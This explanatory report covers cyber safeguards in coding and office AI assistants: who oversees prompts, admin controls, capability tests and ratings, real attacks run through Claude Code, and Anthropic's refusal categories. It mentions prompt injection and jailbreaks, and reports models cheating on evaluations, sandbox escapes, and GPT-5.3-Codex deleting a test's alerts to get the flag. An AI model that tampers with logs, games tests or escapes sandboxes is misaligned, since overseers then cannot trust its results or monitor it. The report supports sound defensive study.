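# Safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks in coding and productivity assistants

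## What is an embedded assistant, and who controls it?

An embedded assistant is an AI model that a company offers inside another product, such as a code editor, a repository host (a site where programmers store and share code), an office suite or a mailbox. The user types a request in ordinary language and gets back an explanation, a draft or working code. Many of these products now also do the job themselves, editing the files and running the tests. A model that uses tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account to carry out a task over many steps is called an agent.

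Every such product has a model developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which trains the model, and a platform operator, which runs the product people use. One company can fill both roles, as Google does with Gemini in Workspace, but they are often separate companies with a contract between them. A third company may own the computers that run the model.

That division matters for security. A model that can find and fix software flaws can also find flaws to exploit. Preventing attacks while still allowing fixes requires someone to act somewhere between the user and the model. How the product is built determines who can do that and what information they have.

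### Two products and their reach

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, the repository host that Microsoft owns. According to GitHub's release notice of 17 November 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available*, users could pick the two models in ten places, including Visual Studio Code, Apple's Xcode, the GitHub website and a phone app. The menu where users pick a model also offers models from other developers.

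An assistant's access depends on which version a programmer uses. GitHub's *Application card*, its public description of the agent features, covers several versions. The cloud agent runs on a temporary machine that GitHub sets up for the task. It takes up an issue (a written note of a bug or a wanted feature), creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code), writes the changes, runs tests and opens a pull request (a proposal that a human can accept or reject). It can access only the repository it is working on and cannot write directly to the main version of the code.

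GitHub's Copilot CLI runs in the terminal of the user's own computer, where it can create, edit and delete files and execute commands. By default it can reach only the folder in which the user started it, and it shows a permission prompt before it changes files or runs potentially dangerous commands. The user can waive those prompts, and GitHub notes that people who use autopilot mode typically do so.

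The office product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft now markets simply as Copilot. It shares a name and an owner with the coding assistant but draws instead on the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, put the total across all customers at more than 19.5 exabytes, with 90 billion emails arriving every week. Users can ask questions in Chat mode or hand over a whole workflow in Cowork. An automatic router picks a model for each job, but employees can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if their organisation allows it.

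Coding and office work increasingly overlap. GitHub's cloud agent can take context from Microsoft 365, and people can assign it tasks from Teams, Slack or Jira, so a chat message can lead to a change in a company's software.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer at a mid-sized firm assigns the cloud agent an issue: invoices show the wrong date for customers in Japan.

GitHub is first in the chain. It can identify the user's account, and the agent responds only to people with write access to the repository. GitHub combines the issue's text with other relevant material to form the prompt, so the model may receive a lot of text that the programmer didn't write. GitHub's content filters then scan the prompt before it reaches the model, and the answer when it comes back. They check for harmful or offensive content and, if the customer has turned this on, for matches with public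 code.

It is hard to tell from outside how much those filters do against cyberattacks. The risks GitHub evaluates its agents for include hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and code vulnerability, meaning insecure code that the model itself writes. The list has no separate category for help with breaking into somebody else's system. GitHub may well test for this under another name, but the list suggests that it leaves much of the work of preventing such help to the model developer.

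GitHub then sends the prompt to the computers that run the chosen model. In July 2026, GitHub used OpenAI's servers and its own Azure infrastructure for OpenAI models, Google Cloud for Gemini, and a mixture of Amazon, Google and Anthropic machines for Anthropic's Claude models. A cloud host has to process the text to run the model, but what it keeps depends on its contract. Amazon promises that Bedrock, its model-hosting service, does not store or log prompts and answers or share them with third parties.

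How much the model developer can see varies. Under GitHub's zero data retention agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic do not store prompts and outputs after processing, although the Anthropic agreement does not cover some preview features. Anthropic's Fable models are the main exception. When GitHub added Claude Fable 5.2 in November, GitHub (2026) told customers that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs by default to run classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect harmful use. Some large customers have a temporary exemption. Whether Anthropic holds a record of the invoice job can therefore depend on which Claude model the programmer chose.

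Two other options leave fewer companies overseeing use. Copilot has also offered Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. GitHub and Microsoft host it themselves and send nothing to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made it. GitHub's filters still apply, but the model's developer does not monitor use as well, and GitHub warns that the model may be less aligned than the others and more likely to produce harmful content. A customer can also connect Copilot CLI to its own choice of model provider. Prompts then go straight to that provider. GitHub, the platform operator, receives usage data but no prompts or code, and in offline mode it does not receive usage data either. It therefore cannot read or block what people do with the tool.

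The model's answer passes through GitHub's filters again on its way back. For an agent, the answer is often an instruction to use a tool, such as running a test, and the result goes back to the model as part of the next prompt. This loop may repeat many times in one task. When the agent saves its changes, GitHub records Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, so anyone auditing the invoice fix a year later can find out who asked for it. GitHub also signs the entry so that later tampering would show, and attaches a link to the full session log.

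A request in Word or Outlook takes a similar path. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the user's emails, chats and files for relevant material, a step called grounding. It then sends the prompt and this material to the model and returns the response to the app. Microsoft stores the prompt and the response. The user can reread or delete the history, and the customer's administrators can search the stored interactions and decide how long to keep them.

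Microsoft has less access to office conversations than the customer does. In documentation from before Anthropic's models joined the product, Microsoft said that its abuse monitoring works in real time without giving the company standing access to customer data, and that it had opted out of the human review available in its Azure OpenAI service. Anthropic now takes part as what Microsoft calls a subprocessor, a contractor that handles customer data under Microsoft's terms. This evidence suggests that the customer, more than either company, holds the lasting record of an office conversation.

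### What the administrator can set

The customer's administrator decides which models staff may use, and the defaults apply if the administrator changes nothing. These defaults vary by model and region. In GitHub Copilot, the GPT-6.2 models switch on automatically unless an administrator has turned off that default or disabled the models. Fable 5.2 stays off until an administrator of a business or enterprise account enables it and thereby accepts the data retention. In its office product, Microsoft enabled Anthropic's models for most commercial customers at the start of 2026 but left them off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries. By June, Microsoft had them on by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for organisations in those regions that had joined after 25 March.

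Administrators can also control where requests go and who can make them. GitHub lets an enterprise restrict Copilot to model servers in its own region, either the United States or the European Union, which also limits which models are available. Microsoft applies the customer's existing login rules to its assistant, such as requiring a second proof of identity or a device that meets company policy. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, a trade-press report of November 2026, describes a new control that lets a company require staff to add custom agents and tool connections through plugins.

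The remaining settings are for monitoring. GitHub's *Custom skills, agents, and MCP servers in usage metrics API* (2026) announced reports, some broken down by user, that name the custom agents and outside tool servers a company's programmers have connected. Microsoft's Agent 365 serves as a register of agents, and Microsoft (2026) counted more than 50 million registrations in the six months after its launch in May. Scalzi's *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (2026) explains that each managed agent gets an identity in the company directory, with owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. The customer's security team can then monitor agents much as it monitors employees, provided the company has paid for the right licence.

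These controls help an honest organisation deal with a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but they do much less when the attacker is the customer. GitHub also sells Fable 5.2 to subscribers on its Pro+ and Max plans, where the policy switch for business and enterprise administrators does not apply, and a criminal group that opens a business account appoints its own administrator. Only the platform operator, the cloud host and the model developer are left to stop those users.

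### Three dangers

A user may misuse the assistant to attack somebody else. An outsider may turn it against its own user by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the assistant reads. Or an agent may exceed its task with no attacker involved. Some companies' risk policies draw a similar line between deliberate misuse and unintentional hazards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

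Depending on the danger, a safeguard may have to protect against the user, an outsider or the assistant itself. Permission checks do little to stop a user who misuses the assistant, because it already has every permission it needs and the harm falls on someone else. Prompt injection targets the user through text that outsiders can write, such as a comment on a public repository, an email or a shared document. Microsoft limits the damage by letting Copilot read only what its user may open, but a hijacked assistant can still read all of that. GitHub filters hidden characters out of comments and issues because they could contain malicious instructions that a human reader wouldn't notice. Agents can also overreach. GitHub warns that users of Copilot CLI may encounter commands that delete files or format a hard drive, and says the user is responsible for what the tool runs.

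Misuse is the main subject here. The other two dangers come up where one safeguard protects against more than one danger. For example, a firewall can stop an agent from sending code to an unapproved address, regardless of why the agent tried.

### How an attack unfolds, and why the same skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers need more than a good exploit, because an intrusion is a sequence of steps they must complete, which security specialists call a "kill chain". Put simply, there are about four steps. Reconnaissance means learning what computers, software and people the target has. Entry means getting a foothold, by using a vulnerability or by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Spread means moving from the first machine to others and gaining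 greater privileges. Theft or damage, the last step, means copying the data, locking the files or shutting something down.

Since the steps depend on one another, the hardest one limits the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to identify these bottlenecks and concentrate safeguards on the steps where a model's help would make the most difference. For example, polishing the wording of a scam email makes little difference if the user could not complete the next step.

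The difficulty is that most of the skills involved are dual use, meaning they serve both defence and attack. Suppose a volunteer who looks after a village hall's website asks an assistant to check the booking form. The assistant reports that the form accepts attachments of any size, so a very large file could fill the server and take the site down. This is a minor vulnerability, and the volunteer fixes it by adding a size limit. Somebody with a grudge against the village hall could have pasted in the same code, asked the same question and received the same answer. The two people differ in whether they are responsible for the site and in what they do next, and the assistant cannot learn either from the code.

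There are four kinds of safeguards, and each provides something the code alone does not. Filters check a request or an answer as it passes and can block it. Monitoring searches recorded activity for signs of misuse, so that someone can investigate and close an account. Access control reserves the most capable models or the loosest restrictions for people who have shown who they are and why they need them. Limits on actions restrict what an agent can access or do, for instance by confining it to one repository. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The Forum classes this training as model-level because it changes the model itself, and it classes measures in the surrounding product as system-level.

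No single party in the chain is well placed to run all four. A model developer can apply the same filter to every product that calls its servers, but it does not administer the firm's repository or mailbox. GitHub can check whether the programmer with the invoice problem has permission to change that code, and the firm's administrator can ask the programmer in person.

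## How can frontier models help an attacker?

A model can help an attacker in three ways. It can let a novice carry out an attack that used to require training, let an expert do familiar work faster or against more targets at once, or do something that attackers could not do before. The importance of each depends on the capability gain, which is how far the model takes an attacker beyond what other available tools already allow. Free hacking tools and published exploits existed before chatbots, so a model that only explains them adds little.

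Developers and outside testers use controlled tests to measure what models can do, while investigators, usually at the developers, reconstruct what attackers have done. The tests cover newer models but simplify real-world conditions. The investigations cover real attacks, but include only attackers who were detected.

### What the tests measure

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. This makes success easy to check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, uses 95 narrow tasks of this sort in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview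 68.6%. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

These exercises test skills in isolation. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, notes that the exercises follow attack paths scripted in advance. They leave out most of what a real campaign depends on, such as deceiving employees and adapting when the defenders respond. Being set an exercise also reveals to the model that there is a flaw to find, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a system and find nothing.

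Testers therefore also build simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where the model has to link many steps. UK AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

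In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had not finished Cooling Tower. Anthropic's model had improved that much without a change of name, so a test result applies to one version of a model and may be out of date a few weeks later.

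Both ranges start after the intruder has a foothold, so they provide little evidence about entry, the step at which many attacks fail. Nobody defends the networks, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. In a real company, defenders may stop an intruder who sets one off. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still worrying, because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

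Exploit benchmarks work at a finer scale, measuring whether a model can build something that takes advantage of a flaw in real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. ExploitGym is larger, with 869 challenges drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, and it gives no credit for partial progress. Unlike most capture-the-flag exercises, both benchmarks use real software, but they leave out everything an attacker does before and after the exploit. ExploitBench also tests V8 by itself, without the browser's other layers of protection.

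### How a score can mislead

A high benchmark score may partly reflect memory of flaws seen in training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this result may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and succeeded with that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized.

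In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut gets the point without showing the skill being tested, so ExploitGym uses a second model to check that each exploit used the intended flaw. But some shortcuts would help a real attacker. In one of OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts and the test blocked it from finishing. It then found an unplanned weakness in the test's logging system, deleted the alerts and collected the flag. After OpenAI patched the weakness, the model failed the scenario.

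Other features of the tests push scores down. Models do better when testers let them work for longer, but longer runs cost more. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each attempt at its ranges, and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. A criminal group or a government might pay for more. Developers can also miss abilities that a model would show with better tools, so OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound.

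### OpenAI's ratings, from 27% to Critical

OpenAI's record is the easiest to follow over time, because the company rates each major model on a published scale. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In the same post, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the level it calls High. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the challenges because they had become too easy for its models.

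Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's concern at this level is that a much greater volume of existing kinds of attack might upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

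A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to the framework, a single actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe, for instance by breaking into military or industrial systems.

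OpenAI's High and Critical levels both concern severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its threat model puts phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) in a separate, lesser category. A model below both levels can still help a petty criminal carry out an attack in which a clinic loses its records, which is a disaster for the clinic but falls well short of the harm that High and Critical measure.

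#### High, as a precaution

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The company had studied past incidents that did severe damage and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High, although it had no definite proof that the model belonged there.

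The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, where it had to find and exploit known flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The large gain came on simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex had passed eight. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, which shows whether the model can complete it at all but gives little indication of how reliably.

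But the same document also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario that required it to evade detection software. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, also gave it a set of long, multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench, and the model solved none of them.

#### Critical

That changed within seven months. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. GPT-5.6 Sol had only reached High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached Critical, and the company released it two days later. GitHub Copilot now offers a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

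The system card compares Astra with Sol on several tests beyond ExploitBench. OpenAI ran the first two tests in the table below, and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how software functions without its source code, in 262 challenges built from 19 programs, with four tries at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software modelled on components that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
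| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long, multi-stage attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's most important evidence came from trials supervised by its own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran code on the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra found several previously unknown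 flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain greater privileges. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names.

Irregular's findings are harder to reconcile with the label Critical. In its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the challenges use real systems grouped by predicted difficulty, so those failures are evidence of Astra's limits on real systems.

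The two sets of results may be compatible, since "hardened" covers a wide range and OpenAI gave Astra a great deal of computing power. But the first condition for Critical requires success against *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI has described its own trials against only two, though it also had evidence from its benchmarks and experts. The public evidence clearly shows that Astra can break some well-protected software without guidance, but readers have to rely more on OpenAI's judgement that it can break many such systems. The company had good reason to be cautious, since the harm from rating such a model too low would fall largely on other people.

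Evading detection remains a relative weakness, and most simulated networks don't test it. On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and 100% at simulated network attacks, but 52% at evading detection. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% on evasion in February, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of challenges may have differed.

All these results show what a model can do with its restrictions loosened. OpenAI's published benchmark scores for Astra, for example, come from a version for approved defensive work, and OpenAI notes that the default product differs. A Copilot user who asks the same model for an exploit should get a refusal or be blocked by a filter. The scores are best read as showing what an attacker could gain if those safeguards failed.

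### Anthropic's Mythos models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic therefore withheld the details.

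Some people thought the company was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside analysis, found that the sceptics had a point about an earlier version of the model, but that the April version was much stronger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid the difference between them. On newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits.

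In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic's greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. An attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them, while defenders mostly need to find them. The volunteer with the booking form, for example, only had to know about the flaw to fix it.

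Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those it published. Version 5.2, released on 9 November, is better still at finding vulnerabilities and escapes from its test environment less often, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

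Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, which Copilot customers can use, is open to everyone and has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A programmer who picks Fable in Copilot to tidy up an invoicing system is therefore using one of the most capable hacking models in existence, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking.

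Leaving out security training does not easily prevent a model from learning to attack software. Anthropic states that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that the model's skill in them probably comes from general improvement. Platform operators buy new models for their ability to read large codebases and to form and test theories about faults, and a model that gets better at these things will also get better at attacking software.

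To track how fast models' cyber capabilities are improving, UK AISI estimates the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that trend. The exact figures are uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the set can no longer measure the model's limits. AISI is building harder tests, including ranges with active defenders.

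### What attackers have done with them

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two cases in which attackers used Claude Code, its coding agent.

The first was a data extortion case that Anthropic described in an August 2025 threat report. A criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The model helped at nearly every stage, from reconnaissance and entry to choosing which data to steal and drafting the demands, so one person could do work that might once have needed a small team.

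In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that an AI model did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

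That percentage measures the model's share of the work, and the decisions left to humans may have mattered disproportionately. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers relied mainly on existing open-source security tools, and the model's contribution was to run them against many targets faster than any human team could.

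Nearly everything the public knows about both cases comes from Anthropic, which had an unusually close view of how the attackers used the model on its service but could see much less of what happened afterwards on the victims' networks. In the espionage case, it published none of the technical traces that other security teams use to check such an account. A developer also has mixed motives in reporting misuse, which is embarrassing but advertises a powerful product and an alert security team. The basic story is credible, but the exact share of work done by the model is one company's estimate.

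Both attackers used models from 2025, which came out well before Mythos Preview or Astra. The errors in the espionage campaign are therefore poor evidence about what the same group could do today.

### Novices, experts and new abilities

The best-supported claim is that frontier models help skilled attackers work faster. Both 2025 cases show this, and the effect is especially clear after a software maker publishes a fix, because the fix shows attackers where to look. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examines flaws that are already public but that many computers have not yet patched. Attackers have always exploited the time between a fix's release and its installation, but turning a fix into an exploit takes skill and time, which has partly protected organisations that are slow to update. Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos on flaws in Firefox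 and Windows that had become public after the model's training data ended. It produced its first demonstration exploit for a flaw in the core of Windows within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). That speed is a concern for a company that installs updates once a month, even if no model ever finds another unknown flaw.

Frontier models reduce the cost of an attack as well as the time it takes. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. With lower costs, attackers who once had to focus on valuable victims can afford to target smaller ones.

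Evidence that frontier models help novices is thinner, partly because few of these tests include any. Experts set up the exercise, supply the tools and interpret the result. The clearest real example comes from the same Anthropic report of August 2025, which described a ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 per package and seemed unable to build the important parts without Claude. Astra's browser trial also suggests that the need for expertise is shrinking, since the experts supplied only a goal and a basic working environment. But the experts also noticed that the first success was against a browser with some of its protections missing. A novice might have ended up with an exploit that failed against every real victim and not known why.

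The claim that frontier models give attackers a wholly new ability is the hardest to establish. Skilled people found zero-day vulnerabilities and linked them into complete attacks long before any model could, but they were scarce and expensive. Mythos Preview and Astra can do much of this without guidance, and Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in a few weeks. That could change who can mount a serious attack, and how often, even if no single attack is of a new kind. The published evidence for Astra's Critical rating mostly concerns the first condition, zero-day exploits. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular has published an example of the second, in which the model devises a new strategy for a complete attack and carries it out against a hardened target.

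## Which security requests should an assistant refuse?

An assistant can rarely tell from the wording of a security request whether it is harmful, because that usually depends on who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to the work.

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and these testers use many of the same methods as criminals. Anthropic writes that the question for such work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

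The text does settle some cases. A request to write ransomware offers an attacker a lot and a defender very little, whoever sends it.

### Anthropic's four categories

When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back into service in summer 2026, it published a four-category list of the cyber activities that the model's classifiers should and should not block. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade outlet, summarised the possible responses as allow, monitor or block.

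| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; tampering with logs; sabotaging a water or power system | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the possible harm is great | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; moving between machines inside a network | Security professionals do this every day, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
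| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Defenders use it more than attackers | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; fixing a known flaw; studying logs after an incident | It improves security and leaves little or no room for abuse | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

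Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

The categories depend more on what the user is doing than on the subject. For example, debugging a piece of malware is prohibited, but taking the same file apart to learn how it works is considered benign. Even so, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, warns ordinary users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

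The scheme also leaves out some activities that matter in an office suite. It prohibits emails that trick somebody into opening malware, but its classifiers don't cover scams with no malware or other cyber element. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of these omitted activities.

Fable 5.1 kept the four categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model refers to them by name and says that its classifiers should block prohibited use for everyone and high-risk dual use for the general public. The evidence for Fable 5.2 is less direct. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, which are both high-risk dual use. The article does not mention the categories, but the main boundary between blocked and allowed requests seems unchanged.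 In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the drop should come from fewer mistaken blocks, though the percentage alone cannot show that.

### Finding flaws that other models miss

Finding vulnerabilities falls under both the high-risk and low-risk dual-use categories. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 was to block the model from finding vulnerabilities unless other widely available models could find them too.

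The reasoning starts with how much capability an attacker would gain. If several public models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable from finding it does little to stop attackers and denies defenders a chance to fix it. An attacker gains a new capability if only Fable can find the flaw. Anthropic was mainly concerned about very complex flaws that usually take a top security expert to find. It didn't want to block all vulnerability finding, because defenders depend on it and the security community has long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic kept automatic exploit generation blocked because attackers can sometimes work from a public report or a patch.

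Before redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic applied this test to a report that showed the model finding vulnerabilities and, in one instance, writing code to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the report had not exposed anything that only Fable could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although it reviewed the report with the government and with Amazon.

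Because the rule compares one model with others, the requests an assistant should refuse change as other models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell then, when nothing else could, would have been a serious danger, but a model that finds it today gives an attacker no advantage because every scanner detects it.

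Anthropic has also changed the rule itself. Since September, starting with Fable 5.1, it has let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but has continued to block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that most software makers ship. People who have the source code are more often defenders, while an attacker may have only the binary. The test is rough, because criminals can download open-source code too and, as Anthropic accepts, some people study binaries for innocent reasons. But it is easier to apply, because a classifier can often identify a file's type, whereas it can't easily estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

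Anthropic doesn't attribute the change to progress elsewhere, but one of its own tests suggests why the change weakened protection only a little. The test covered about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, which already let everyone search source code, did so in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, however, compared with four for Opus 5. Fable's advantage over Opus 5, which was already public, was therefore mostly in exploits, which remained blocked.

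More recent results are less reassuring. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The original rule would have withheld those flaws from the public. If Fable 5.2 still allows everyone to search source code, a criminal with a subscription can look for them too.

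Another weakness of a rule based on what others can do is that the least cautious developer sets the standard. Once someone releases an open-weight model that can find a certain kind of flaw, nobody can take it back, and every other developer has a reason to let its assistant do the same.

### How OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI bases its rules mainly on who the user is. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in spring 2026, describes three levels of access: GPT-5.5 for ordinary users, GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group that protects critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

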